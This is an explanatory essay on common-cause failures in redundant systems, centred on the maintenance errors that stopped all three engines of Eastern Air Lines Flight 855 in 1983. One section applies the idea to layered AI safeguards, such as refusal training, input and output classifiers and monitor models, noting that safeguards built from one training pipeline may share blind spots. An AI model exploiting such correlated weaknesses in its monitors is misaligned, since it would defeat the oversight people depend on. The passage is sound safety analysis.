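# Identical maintenance on redundant engines as a common cause of failure

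## Why airliners carry several engines and how the engines can fail together

An airliner carries more engines than it needs to stay in the air, so that it can survive the loss of one. Engineers call this redundancy. A twin-engine jet can fly on one engine, and the three-engine jets that entered service in the 1960s could keep flying with two shut down. Data centres keep spare power supplies and nuclear plants keep spare pumps for the same reason.

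A redundant engine helps only if it still works when another has stopped. Failures are independent when one does not change the chance of another. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables two or more redundant units, and maintenance can be that cause. On 5 May 1983, all three engines of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a Lockheed L-1011, failed after it left Miami, though the aircraft returned and landed safely. *The Eastern Airlines L1011 Common Mode Engine Failure*, a short synopsis, attributes the failures to maintenance. Two mechanics had worked on the engines, and both had fitted parts from the same stock room without the required oil seals.

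### What independence is worth

Suppose that each of three engines has a probability q of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is q³. Let q be 0.01, which is higher than the rate for real engines but makes the arithmetic easy. In a million flights, on average, engine one fails on 10,000, engine two also fails on 100 of those, and engine three also fails on one of those 100.

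The step from 10,000 flights to 100 assumes that the engines fail independently. If whatever stopped engine one is also present in engine two, engine two fails on far more than one in a hundred of those 10,000 flights, perhaps on nearly all of them, and the two failure rates can no longer be multiplied.

*Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a law-review history of long-distance flying on two engines, reports that in 1952 a piston engine failed about once in 4,000 flight hours and a double failure happened about once in 8 million. The second figure seems to be calculated rather than counted from accidents. Either engine of a twin can fail first, so the aircraft loses one about every 2,000 hours. If the other must then run for an hour to reach an airport, it fails on one such occasion in 4,000, which gives one double failure in 8 million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 200 aircraft,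 each flying 2,500 hours a year, would have a double failure every sixteen years. When Boeing was selling its three-engine 727 jet a decade later, the figure for two of its engines shutting down was 1 in 7.7 million, but this explicitly covered only independent causes, so it left out any single cause that could stop both.

### The common-cause fraction

Leaving those causes out can make the answer wrong by orders of magnitude. Zio (2025), in lecture slides on dependent failures, warns that doing so grossly underestimates risk, and lists human error in maintenance among the root causes of such failures. The simplest correction adds one number, the common-cause fraction, written β (beta). It is the share of a unit's failures whose cause also disables the other units. Apostolakis (2007), in *RPRA 6. Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, slides for an MIT course, defines it as the rate of common-cause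 failures divided by the rate of all failures.

The method splits each engine's failure probability q into two parts. A part βq comes from causes that take out every engine at once, and the remaining (1 − β)q comes from causes that affect that engine alone. All three engines can then fail in either of two ways, by one shared cause or by three separate ones:

P(all three fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)³

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The separate part is 0.009 cubed, or about 0.0000007, which is too small to matter. The chance that all three engines fail has therefore risen from one in a million to about one in a thousand, although each engine is as reliable as before and nine out of ten of its failures still affect no other engine.

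The same formula gives the value of each extra engine:

| Engines | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

The second engine cuts the risk about ninefold, but the third and fourth add almost nothing, because the common-cause risk, βq, does not depend on the number of engines. Halving q divides the independent risk for three engines by eight but the common-cause risk only by two, so better engines also help less than one would expect. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01, with the same engines, divides the total risk by about ten.

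*Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of course slides on data centre reliability, gives an example of ten units, each with a failure probability q of 0.01. If the units fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. If just 1% of each unit's failures are shared by all ten (β = 0.01), that chance rises to 10⁻⁴.

Apostolakis reports an estimate of 0.13 from an analysis of 474 reports of in-flight anomalies on the Space Shuttle orbiter, so 0.1 is a reasonable round number for complicated, carefully maintained flight hardware. The value for jet engines could differ a good deal and would depend on how an airline services them. The model is also crude because it assumes that every common cause stops all the units. Real ones sometimes stop only two engines out of three, according to the data-centre slides.

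### Faults from the drawing board and faults from the hangar

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed causes that can disable several engines together in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), a proposed rule on long-distance flights. Some come from outside the aircraft, such as volcanic ash, bird strikes, lightning and contaminated fuel. The list also includes shared design faults, in hardware or software, and simultaneous maintenance on more than one engine.

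A design fault is in every engine of the type from the day it leaves the factory, so the fault can affect the whole world fleet. But a large fleet also gives engineers many chances to find the fault before it stops two engines on the same aircraft. Engines on one airliner have often run for different numbers of hours, so a weakness that appears with wear will tend to appear in one of them first. Once the fault is found, the manufacturer can change the design and the regulator can order every airline to adopt the change.

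Well-designed engines that have flown for years without trouble can still fail together if mechanics make the same mistake on all of them in a single maintenance visit. The trouble then starts at the same time in each engine, so differences in age no longer spread the failures out. Fleet-wide reliability figures give little warning of this, since they describe correctly assembled engines. The data-centre slides describe two ways it happens: a manufacturer supplies defective replacement parts that go into every unit of a class, or staff repeat a wrong maintenance procedure on every unit. Either could happen at an airline even if no mechanic worked on more than one engine.

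Some double engine failures have no shared cause. The FAA's proposal puts cascading failures, in which the loss of one engine leads to the loss of another, in a separate category. It gives the example of a worn engine that fails when the crew increases its power after the first engine has quit. These failures are not independent, but only one of the engines was worn. Keeping the surviving engine in good condition protects against this kind of failure, but not against a mistake that mechanics have just made on both engines.

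### Why a dormant fault is the worst case

Redundancy depends on someone noticing the first failure. When an engine stops in flight, the crew notices at once and diverts to an airport, so the remaining engines have to keep the aircraft flying only until it lands. Mechanics then repair the failed engine before the aircraft carries passengers again.

A dormant fault, which shows no sign until the system is used or stressed, undermines this arrangement. Examples are a standby pump that would not start, or a joint that holds while the engine is cold but leaks once the oil is under pressure. Suppose that a fault develops in a unit once in 10,000 hours. If it is visible and the crew can land within an hour, the unit is out of action in flight for about one hour in 10,000. If it is dormant and mechanics look for it only every 1,000 hours, it goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so the chance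 that the unit is already faulty at any given moment is about 5 percent.

A dormant fault in one engine leaves an aircraft with one spare fewer than its crew believes it has, which is bad but survivable because the other engines are sound. The same dormant fault in every engine leaves it with no spares, while every instrument reads normal and the airline sends it off as fully fit to fly. The engines also share the stress that exposes the fault, since they start together, operate at similar power and run for the same hours. The failures are therefore likely to come close together, possibly too close for the crew to reach an airport between the first and the last. Where mechanics introduced the fault, the 5 percent above is too low, because the fault was certain to be in every engine at take-off.

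The data-centre slides rate design and material flaws as very hard to anticipate and mitigate, but rate human errors, such as repeating a wrong procedure, as easy to mitigate if feedback identifies the error promptly. A dormant fault undermines this advantage because the feedback may not arrive until the aircraft is in the air.

Regulators in both nuclear power and aviation have addressed the problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of common-cause failures at power plants. Under its guidance, two or more components can meet the first criterion for such an event without having failed, if they had deficiencies that would have made them fail when a signal called on them to work. In aviation, AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) describes new American standards that aim to reduce the risk of catastrophe from latent failures, also called dormant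 faults. The rule itself, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), covers engines as well as flight controls. But it governs how manufacturers assess the safety of a new aircraft's systems, and a sound assessment of the design cannot guarantee that a mechanic will fit every seal.

### The 60-minute rule

In addition to relying on spare engines, regulators limited how far a flight could be from a place to land. From 1936, American airlines that flew twin-engine piston aircraft had to show that landing fields lay at least every 100 miles along the route, DeSantis writes, and by 1945 the limit for aircraft with two or three engines was 45 minutes' flying time. In 1953 it became the 60-minute rule, which barred aircraft with fewer than four engines from going more than an hour from a suitable airport. The hour is calculated at cruising speed with one engine stopped. The Code of Federal Regulations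 (2011), in its paragraph on piston aircraft, also specifies still air, so a tailwind cannot increase the permitted distance.

After one engine of a twin fails, the risk that the other fails independently grows with every hour it has to run. If engines fail once in 4,000 hours, that risk is about 1 in 4,000 for a one-hour diversion and 3 in 4,000 for a three-hour diversion. Four engines also had an advantage over two because piston engines failed more often as they grew more powerful, and an aircraft with four could use smaller ones. Even so, engines failed so often on the four-engine Boeing Stratocruiser that people nicknamed it the Boeing trimotor.

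Jet engines were much more reliable, and in the 1960s the FAA freed three-engine jets from the limit if they could meet its climb requirements with two engines out. Twins remained subject to it, apart from some 75-minute routes in the Caribbean from the 1970s. The FAA later described the premise that two-engine airliners were less safe than those with three or four, particularly over very long distances. When Boeing asked for a change in 1980, the FAA's administrator, Lynn Helms, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed it. He later explained that he doubted one engine could power the electrical, hydraulic and de-icing systems as well as keep the aircraft flying, and that this worried him more than engine reliability.

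ETOPS rules (now short for "extended operations") cover flights that go beyond a specified flying time from a usable airport. The FAA introduced them as a policy in 1985, allowing two-engine airliners to exceed the 60-minute limit if the airline and aircraft met stricter standards of reliability and maintenance. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) turned the policy into regulation and extended it to passenger aircraft with more than two engines, which had previously been exempt from the limit. A third engine greatly reduces the risk of losing all engines to independent failures, but the table above shows that it adds little protection when the failures share a cause.

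### The same question about AI safeguards

Developers of AI models also use several layers of protection, and they too have reason to ask whether the layers share a source. An AI safeguard is anything that developers use to prevent or catch harmful behaviour by an AI model, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, a classifier that screens its inputs and outputs, or a second model that watches the first. A training pipeline is the data, starting model, grading methods and code used to make a model or a safeguard. If several safeguards come from one pipeline, a flaw in it could be present in all of them, much as a bad batch of parts can end up in every engine. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent,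 but still 0.1 if they always occur together. They note that several current techniques can easily be combined with the same training sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. In a variant where an AI does the grading, earlier work had found that training succeeds even when the grader and the model being trained start from the same base model. This is convenient, but the two could then share a blind spot. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many failure modes are common to several techniques, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and excludes monitoring, so it gives no estimate of β for a model and the classifier or second model that guards it.

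## Twelve oil losses at Eastern Air Lines, September 1981 to March 1983

Flight 855 was the thirteenth case in twenty months of an Eastern L-1011 losing engine oil because of trouble with a master chip detector, a magnetic plug in an engine's oil line that collects metal particles as a warning of wear. No aircraft lost more than one engine in the first twelve cases. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists all thirteen in its *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984).

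### How the detector leaks

The L-1011 had three Rolls-Royce RB211 engines, each with its own master chip detector. To fit a detector, a mechanic pushes its magnetic probe through a check valve, which closes the hole in the oil line when no detector is in place. The probe holds the valve open and sits in the oil, where it attracts metal particles. With the valve open, two O-ring seals, each in its own groove on the probe, keep the pressurised oil in.

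An engine loses oil faster with a detector that lacks its rings than with no detector. If a mechanic forgets the whole part, the valve stays shut and only a little oil gets past it. The NTSB estimated that an engine in this state would run for about five hours before a low-pressure warning. If the mechanic fits the part without rings, the probe opens the valve and oil escapes as soon as the engine starts. Two of Flight 855's engines each lost about 15 quarts (14 litres) in 33 to 37 minutes, from tanks that hold 21 quarts when full. The NTSB did not test the leak rate, so the difference in timing is approximate.

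One ring is enough to hold the oil in, so the pair is a small redundant system. The second ring helps if the first splits or hardens, but not if a mechanic installs the detector without rings, because the same oversight leaves out both.

### Why mechanics opened the oil system so often

Rolls-Royce originally asked airlines to inspect the detector every 250 flight-hours. In September 1981, after meeting with the FAA and the airlines that flew the engine, it recommended a nominal interval of 25 hours because of a series of engine failures, some of them dangerous.

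The NTSB's *Eastern Airlines Flight 935, Lockheed L-1011-385, N309EA, Near Colts Neck, New Jersey* (1982) describes the worst of the twelve losses. Each of the aircraft's RB211 engines has a bearing that holds the front fan's shaft in place. By April 1982 that bearing had failed 259 times in about 10 million hours of running. In 1981 it failed 0.024 times per 1,000 hours, compared with 0.001 for similar bearings in Pratt & Whitney and General Electric engines. In three of the 1981 failures, an oil fire weakened the fan shaft until it broke. The third happened on Eastern Flight 935 on 22 September, just after it left Newark. The loose fan broke out through the side of the tail, disabled three of the four hydraulic systems and jammed the rudder pedals. The crew landed in New York and nobody was hurt.

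The bearing had overheated from lack of oil, and its steel balls had ground into their track. A bearing this damaged can shed metal, so a magnet in the oil may reveal the problem before the bearing fails, if someone checks the magnet often enough.

Eastern had been changing its detectors about every 90 flight-hours and replacing the rings only if they were defective. Under the new procedure, its mechanics changed the detectors whenever an L-1011 stayed overnight at Miami, Atlanta, New York, Boston or Newark. This happened about every 22 flight-hours, or up to 40 if the aircraft's schedule kept it away from those stations. Each aircraft had its detectors changed every few days, and almost every night mechanics were opening the oil systems on all three engines of some aircraft in the fleet.

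A bearing that fails 0.024 times per 1,000 hours fails about once in 42,000 hours. At 22-hour intervals, mechanics would open an engine's oil system about 1,900 times for every bearing failure they could catch. The check could also catch distress in other parts of the engine, but it still made sense only if mechanics very rarely made a mistake doing it.

### The twelve incidents

The station in this table is the one whose mechanics had last done the detector check.

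| Date | Station | Fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 1981 | Miami | No detector | One engine shut down; flight completed |
| 9 November 1981 | Atlanta | Seals missing | One engine shut down; unscheduled landing |
| 11 November 1981 | Miami | Seals missing | One engine shut down; unscheduled landing |
| 12 December 1981 | New York (JFK) | Detector improperly fitted | One engine shut down; unscheduled landing |
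| 14 January 1982 | New York (JFK) | Seals missing | One engine shut down; unscheduled landing |
| 14 January 1982 | Atlanta | No detector | No shutdown; flight completed |
| 24 March 1982 | Boston | Detector improperly fitted | One engine shut down; flight completed |
| 19 August 1982 | Miami | No detector | No shutdown; flight completed |
| 11 October 1982 | Miami | Seals leaking | No shutdown; flight completed |
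| 2 December 1982 | Miami | Seals deteriorated | One engine shut down; unscheduled landing |
| 14 December 1982 | Miami | Seals damaged | One engine shut down; unscheduled landing |
| 7 March 1983 | Miami | Seals missing | No shutdown; unscheduled landing |

The outcomes fit the mechanism well. All three flights that left without a detector reached their destinations, and all four that left with a detector but no O-rings had to land early. The first incident came three weeks before Flight 935, so it may have happened under the old 90-hour schedule.

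Miami accounts for seven of the twelve losses. It may have done more of the checks than the other stations, and without a count of checks at each station, it is impossible to tell whether its mechanics were more careless.

### Work card 7204 and the training that went with it

Mechanics did the check from Eastern's work card 7204, which listed steps to sign off one by one. After the incidents of September to November 1981, the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Eastern told the airline's director of line maintenance that the FAA would impose a new procedure if Eastern did not correct the problem. Eastern revised the card in December. Mechanics now had to put new O-rings on the detector at every change, then motor the engine (turn it with its starter without lighting it) to pressurise the oil and look for leaks. Eastern also issued Special Training Procedure 49-81 to explain the new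 card.

The NTSB's counts of incidents before and after this change differ. The analysis in its accident report gives three before the new card and nine after it. The report's table shows four by 12 December, as does the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), a letter to the FAA that lists eight more after those four. The counts probably differ because the FAA made its demand after the third incident, and the fourth occurred in the same month as the revision.

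The NTSB thought the card clear and easy to understand, and concluded that a mechanic who carried out every step could not have left the rings off. Much of the trouble was that the night shift's work in Miami bore little resemblance to the card. The general foreman of the night shift said he knew of no mechanic who routinely replaced the rings. Mechanics took detectors from a cabinet in the foreman's office, and these came with rings already on. They assumed that the day shift had fitted the rings, or that the technical field representative had done so when he examined and cleaned the used detectors. The Miami maintenance manager also believed that the day shift fitted them. The director of line maintenance could only speculate that other staff had been replacing the rings, or that someone had cleaned some detectors and put them back into use with the old rings.

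So mechanics signed for a step they believed somebody else had done. On most nights this did no harm, because the O-rings were already on the detectors. But the card was supposed to ensure a final check of each detector before it went into the engine, and in practice the airline relied on whoever stocked the cabinet to fit the rings.

The incident of 2 December 1982 might have revealed this. Eastern recorded deteriorated seals a year after the card began to require new ones, although a ring that a mechanic renews every 22 flight-hours has little time to deteriorate. A bad batch of rings could also explain the deterioration, but either explanation was a reason to check where the rings were coming from.

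The motoring check should have caught a detector without O-rings, whatever the reason they were missing. The card told mechanics to "motor the engine and check the chip detector for leaks" but didn't say for how long. The two who later worked on Flight 855's engines thought ten seconds was enough. Their general foreman expected them to wait until the oil pressure peaked and had no minimum time in mind. Eastern tested the check after the accident and found that a leak became visible at about 20 seconds. A mechanic who motored the engine for ten seconds could therefore see no leak and sign the card in good faith.

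Training did little to close these gaps. Eastern posted its special procedures on a bulletin board and kept them in binders at the general foreman's desk. Mechanics were supposed to read them there, but nobody checked that they did, and the two mechanics on Flight 855 had never read procedure 49-81. Eastern also did not send the procedure to flight crews, so pilots had no particular reason to think of chip detectors when an oil gauge reading fell.

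The remedy was also narrow. The NTSB judged that Eastern had aimed it mainly at detectors fitted without rings, but only two of the eight later incidents involved that fault. In the other six, mechanics had left out the detector or fitted it badly, or the rings were in poor condition.

### One mechanic at a time

Eastern's managers discussed each incident on a daily conference call and had supervisors at the station investigate it. Each investigation found the mechanics at fault. The director of line maintenance reviewed the work card each time, decided it was adequate, and had the mechanic reprimanded, retrained or suspended without pay where he thought it appropriate.

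There was reason to blame individual mechanics. In every case somebody had signed for work he had not done properly, and the NTSB did not excuse the mechanics who serviced the Flight 855 aircraft. But if a few careless people had been the cause, disciplining them should have reduced the number of cases, and the cases continued for another fifteen months at four different stations.

Managers also had trouble seeing the oil losses as a group. The Miami maintenance manager said he learned there had been twelve only after Flight 855, and thought most managers did not know the number because the incidents were scattered around the system. But the director of line maintenance believed every line maintenance manager knew of them. Eastern's main reliability database recorded only problems that caused a shutdown, a delay or a cancellation. Eastern's flight safety department, which might have looked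 for a trend across the airline, did not receive every report and in 1983 shrank to two people.

Another measure from 1981 made the pattern of oil losses even harder to notice. After Flight 935, Eastern told its crews to shut down an RB211 at once if the vibration monitor showed a sudden jump, even if the reading then returned to normal. Many of these alarms were false. Eastern's in-flight shutdown rate, the number of engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine hours, was between 0.1 and 0.3 from January to August 1981 and reached 0.95 in October. Eastern's monthly figures add up to 207 shutdowns from September 1981 to April 1983, and only eight of those came from chip detectors. The propulsion engineers knew about the eight, but they were mainly worried about vibration, and they attributed the detector problems to people not following a valid procedure.

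The FAA's inspector reasoned in much the same way. He knew of every incident, since Eastern reported them weekly. He had the card changed, and in January 1982 FAA inspectors met Eastern's managers, from vice-presidents down to foremen, to discuss how to put the change into practice. After that he considered the problem of missing seals solved. After further cases, the FAA reviewed Eastern's investigation and made sure the airline had disciplined and retrained the mechanic.

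Between October 1982 and May 1983, FAA staff carried out more than 500 inspections of Eastern, about two a day, and four of the twelve incidents occurred in those months. In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB reported that the inspector did not know whether any of his colleagues had ever watched a mechanic change a chip detector under the new card. He had not requested trend data from the FAA's computers or asked whether other L-1011 airlines had the same trouble. The data would probably have been of little help. He had sent no reports on Eastern's detectors to the FAA's national database of service difficulties, because the rules did not require them and he had not judged the incidents significant. A later search of the database found only three detector cases among all airlines.

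The NTSB concluded that the FAA had treated the incidents as "unique, disconnected events". It added in its accident report that inspectors should have recognized from the number of incidents alone that the problem went beyond individual lapses.

### Three other airlines with the same engine

Eastern's engineers had one good reason to blame individual mechanics rather than the procedure. They had asked other RB211 operators, who used essentially the same procedure without the same shutdowns. But the difference could also have come from how Eastern supplied parts, trained people or supervised them, and any of those would have affected many mechanics at once.

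After the accident, the NTSB examined three other large American airlines that flew the L-1011. All did the check at 25 hours or less, with two O-rings on each detector. They differed in the details:

| | Eastern | The other three |
|---|---|---|
| O-rings | New at every check, according to the card | New when needed |
| Leak check afterwards | Motored the engine | One ran the engine; two did neither |
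| Safety pin to hold the detector in | None until after May 1983 | Two used one |
| Shutdowns caused by detectors | Eight before Flight 855 | None at two airlines; four at the third |

At the third airline, detectors fell out three times in 1982, and an O-ring leaked in early 1983. The FAA's inspector told the NTSB that no other airline had had similar problems. These four shutdowns were arguably similar, although none involved a detector fitted without O-rings.

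Two of the three airlines never had a detector shutdown, and two did no leak check, so at least one had no such shutdowns without checking for leaks. The motoring check for leaks therefore cannot fully explain the difference. The rule on O-rings may have mattered more. A mechanic who leaves a sound ring in place cannot forget to reinstall it, whereas Eastern's card called for a new pair every time. That explanation is also incomplete, because the night mechanics in Miami were not changing the rings anyway.

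Eastern may also have had wider troubles with the engine. Rolls-Royce's figures for 1982, which exclude false vibration alarms and detector problems, put Eastern's shutdown rate at 0.27 per 1,000 hours and the other airlines' at 0.08, 0.11 and 0.20. The NTSB did not say how many detector changes the other airlines had made, so their shutdowns cannot be converted into an error rate to compare with Eastern's.

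### The odds of three bare detectors at once

Eastern's engineering department estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981. Before Flight 855, the seals had been missing four times, which is 4 in 100,000. If mechanics changed detectors in sets of three, they did about 33,000 three-engine services. If the omissions were independent, the chance of three in one service is 0.00004 cubed, and the expected number of such services is

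33,000 × 0.00004³ ≈ 0.000000002

or about two billionths. Eastern would have had to repeat those nineteen months nearly 500 million times to expect it once, and it happened on the first run.

The calculation assumes that every change carried the same risk, that Eastern knew of every omission, and that an omission on one engine did not make another more likely on the next. The second assumption is fairly safe, because an engine loses its oil within a flight if its detector has no rings. The weakest input is the figure of 100,000 changes. Dividing Eastern's monthly shutdown counts by its monthly rates gives about 340,000 engine-hours from October 1981 to April 1983, or only about 16,000 changes at one every 22 hours. That raises the error rate to 1 in 4,000 and, over about 5,300 services, the expected number of triple omissions to about 1 in 12 million. This is about forty times the earlier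 result but still far too low to account for Flight 855, so the assumption of independence has to be dropped. On the night before that flight, all three detectors came out of the stock room together, without rings.

Over the same 340,000 hours, Eastern could expect about eight fan bearing failures at the 1981 rate for the whole RB211 fleet. Detector faults led to seven engine shutdowns in that period, so the 25-hour check caused nearly one shutdown for every bearing failure it might have caught. The check could still have been worthwhile for a single engine, since a failed bearing can throw a fan through the side of the aircraft and a leaking detector usually leads to one precautionary shutdown. It is harder to justify if leaks can start in every engine on the same night, because bearings are much less likely to fail in all the engines at once.

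Including Flight 855, Eastern's mechanics left seals off seven engines, and three of those omissions shared a cause. This gives a common-cause fraction of 0.43, though one event is far too little to fix the number. In April 1983 the same calculation would have given zero, because all four omissions until then had been on single engines. That record was weak reassurance, because even if half of all such mistakes had affected every engine on the aircraft, four single-engine cases in a row would still occur one time in sixteen. Eastern could have learned from counting shutdowns that it had a problem with chip detectors, but to learn that the problem could affect three engines at once, someone would have had to trace the detectors back to the cabinet and ask who fitted the seals.

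## Flight 855 and the night before it, May 1983

The L-1011 that became Flight 855 arrived in Miami on 4 May 1983 and stayed overnight at Eastern's terminal, so it was due for a check of its chip detectors. A foreman on the night shift gave work card 7204 to two mechanics. Both were licensed in the United States to work on airframes and engines, and Eastern estimated that each had changed more than 100 detectors. Eastern used a separate inspector only for tasks it had marked as needing one, and the NTSB mentions no inspector in its account of that night.

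### Three detectors from the stock room

At about 01:30 on 5 May, one of the mechanics went to the cabinet in the foreman's office, where he had always collected detectors with their O-rings already on. The cabinet was empty, so he drew three detectors from the stock room, which he had never done before. Each came in a sealed, semi-transparent plastic package with a tag marking it serviceable. None had O-rings on, and according to Stephen Carbone's commentary *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned XXIX*, from Aviation Lessons Unlearned, the packages held no loose ones either.

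Falke (1996), in *Re*, a reply in an internet newsgroup thread about ETOPS, gives a plausible reason for the bare detectors. The metal plug keeps indefinitely, but the seal ages and has a date on it, so stores kept the two apart. This is weak evidence, because Falke was writing thirteen years later and could not recall the date of the accident, but it fits the work card, which told mechanics to put on new rings themselves. If Falke was right, bare detectors were normal in the stock room and not the result of an error there.

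The tag applied to the detector, but both men took it to cover the seals as well. The second mechanic testified that a tagged part was "ready to be placed into service". He said that when parts from the stock room needed O-rings, the rings almost always came in the same container, so a mechanic knew he had to fit them. By that reasoning, a detector packaged without loose rings already had them fitted.

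Eastern therefore had two sources of detectors that differed in one small but important way. The difference did not matter as long as the cabinet was full. The general foreman said mechanics rarely drew detectors from the stock room, so few people would have had a chance to notice the difference.

### Two mechanics and three engines

The first mechanic gave his colleague one package for engine 2 and kept the others for engines 1 and 3. This was the usual way to divide the job, because a mechanic can reach the two wing engines from the ground but needs a lift to reach the one in the tail.

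He drove out to the aircraft on a tug, with the packages on the seat beside him, and used its headlights to see the service door on engine 1. He had to reach four to six inches (10 to 15 cm) inside the door to get to the detector. He could not see the detector with his hand on it, so he worked by feel, as he usually did. He took out the old detector, pushed in the new one and did the same on engine 3. He said later that once a detector was in the engine, he could not feel whether it had rings.

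The second mechanic rode up to engine 2 on a lift truck. The detector was directly above his head, and he needed a flashlight to see the parts clearly, even with a lamp inside the engine cowling. He removed the old detector with one hand while catching the dripping oil with a rag in the other, then picked up the new detector from a ledge and fitted it. He accepted that it was his job to make sure the detector was complete, but he had not looked for the rings.

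The men worked in different places, in different light and from different positions, yet they made the same mistake. They had a good deal in common:

- All three detectors came from one stock room in one trip, and all three were bare.
- All three packages had the same kind of tag, which both men took as a sign that the part was complete.
- Both men had always received detectors with the rings on, so neither expected to find one without.
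- Both worked from the same card and were used to signing for new rings that they had not fitted.
- One leak check, by one of the two men, covered all three engines.

The shared source of parts put the same fault in every package, and the other four items removed the chances of catching it. If each man had independently looked at his detectors on half of all nights, both would have missed the fault only one time in four. Either could have saved all three engines, because finding one bare detector would have given him good reason to check the other two. But neither man was in the habit of looking, so having two men did not make the fault more likely to be caught.

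Eastern split the work on the three engines between two mechanics, with two engines for one man and one for the other. The message that Falke was answering wrongly attributes the improper servicing of all three to one person. The mistake matters because it suggests that a second mechanic would have been enough to prevent the accident. *Simultaneous Engine Maintenance Increases Operating Risks* (1999), a Flight Safety Foundation bulletin for mechanics, recommends servicing engines at different times and, where that is not feasible, using different workers on each engine or each pair of engines. Eastern's split came close to the second suggestion. The bulletin also suggests strict control over how an airline prepares and stores its kits of parts, and a check on the ground by at least one person who did not do the work. These two suggestions address what went wrong in Miami more directly.

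### Ten seconds of motoring

When both men had finished, the first mechanic went to the cockpit and motored each engine for about ten seconds. They found no oil at any of the three detectors. Eastern's tests later showed that a leak appeared only after about 20 seconds, because the starter has to turn the engine long enough to push oil to the detector. Another ten seconds on each engine would probably have exposed all three leaks.

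The NTSB believed that a properly defined check would have caught the mistake. The mechanics and their general foreman did not know how far the oil had to travel, so the ten seconds of motoring was a guess. The tests on the three engines were not independent, because a test too short to reveal a leak on one engine is too short on all of them.

One mechanic then signed every step on the card for both men, although each should have signed for his own work. The removed detectors went to the technical field representative, who examined them for metal particles. Afterwards, one of the mechanics took them to the stock room instead of leaving them with the representative. The Miami maintenance manager said this was wrong. It was also one way a used detector could get into the stock room without new rings.

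### From 08:56 to 09:46

Flight 855 carried 162 passengers and ten crew on a trip to Nassau that should have taken 37 minutes. Captain Richard Boddy had about 12,000 flying hours but only 13 in the L-1011, and a supervisory check captain, Steve Thompson, sat beside him. The flight engineer, Dudley Barnes, had the most experience in the L-1011, with 2,666 hours. He saw no oil when he walked round the aircraft before departure, as expected with the engines stopped.

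| Time | Height and position | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:56 | Miami | Take-off |
| 09:08 | 23,000 feet | Aircraft levels off; all three oil gauges show about 18 quarts |
| 09:10 | 23,000 feet | Crew begins the descent towards Nassau |
| 09:15:15 | 15,000 feet | Low-oil-pressure light for engine 2; crew shuts it down |
| 09:15:26 | 12,300 feet, 50 miles from Nassau | Captain asks to return to Miami |
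| 09:18:36 | Flying towards Miami | Controllers clear the aircraft to climb to 20,000 feet |
| By 09:23 | Climbing through 15,000 feet | Low-pressure lights for engines 3 and 1; all three quantity gauges read zero |
| 09:23:15 | 16,000 feet | Crew tells controllers that the gauges are probably faulty |
| 09:28:20 | 16,000 feet, 80 miles from Miami | Engine 3 stops |
| 09:33:20 | About 12,000 feet | Engine 1 stops, leaving no engine running |
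| 09:33:38 | 55 miles from Miami | Crew reports that no engines are working |
| 09:38:18 | 4,000 feet, 22 miles from Miami | Engine 2 restarts on the third attempt |
| 09:46 | Miami | Aircraft lands on one engine |

The captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine, when engine 2 shut down. It supplied electricity and hydraulic pressure throughout, so the crew could steer the aircraft with no engines running, but the aircraft was losing about 1,600 feet a minute. At 4,000 feet it was two and a half minutes from the sea, and at 250 knots it would have covered about ten more miles, less than half the distance to Miami.

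### The decision to turn back

At 09:15 the flight engineer's gauges showed 8 quarts of oil in engine 2, with oil pressure varying between 15 and 25 pounds per square inch, below the normal minimum of 30. Engines 1 and 3 showed about 15 quarts each and normal pressure. He was used to readings up to three quarts above or below 18, so 15 did not worry him.

The 15-quart readings for engines 1 and 3 were probably too high. At their average leak rate, each engine would have lost about 8 quarts in the 19 minutes since take-off, leaving about 10. The NTSB also doubted the readings, because both gauges fell to zero in the next eight minutes. It thought that either the leaks had suddenly become faster or the engines had held less than 15 quarts at the start of those eight minutes. Even by the flight engineer's own three-quart margin, the true figure could have been 12.

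The captain had to choose between Nassau, 50 miles ahead, and Miami, about 110 miles behind. Nassau had no radar, cloud at 1,000 feet, lower cloud to the south and east, and thunderstorms to the north, and a light aircraft was due to land first. Miami had good visibility and a straight approach. He chose Miami because he expected to land sooner there, and the NTSB agreed that he was probably right and that his decision was appropriate. An L-1011 can fly on two engines without a significant loss of safety, so he had no urgent reason to attempt a harder landing in poor weather.

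That reasoning depended on engine 2's fault being unrelated to the other two engines. If he had known that all three had the same leak, the nearer airport would have looked much better. Flying 50 miles at 250 knots takes 12 minutes, not counting extra time for the approach. Engine 3 ran for 13 minutes after engine 2's warning light came on, and engine 1 for 18. The return flight began with a climb, and the extra power may have drained the oil faster. The NTSB thought the aircraft might have reached Nassau before the other engines stopped, but it could not be sure because it did not know the rate of the leak or how long the landing would have taken.

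### "One in millions"

When all three gauges read zero, the crew decided the gauges were wrong. They told the controllers that the chance of three engines losing their oil was "almost nil", and the captain later put it at "one in millions I would think". For three independent mistakes, his estimate was, if anything, too high, because even the higher of the two error rates estimated earlier gives one such case in 64 billion services.

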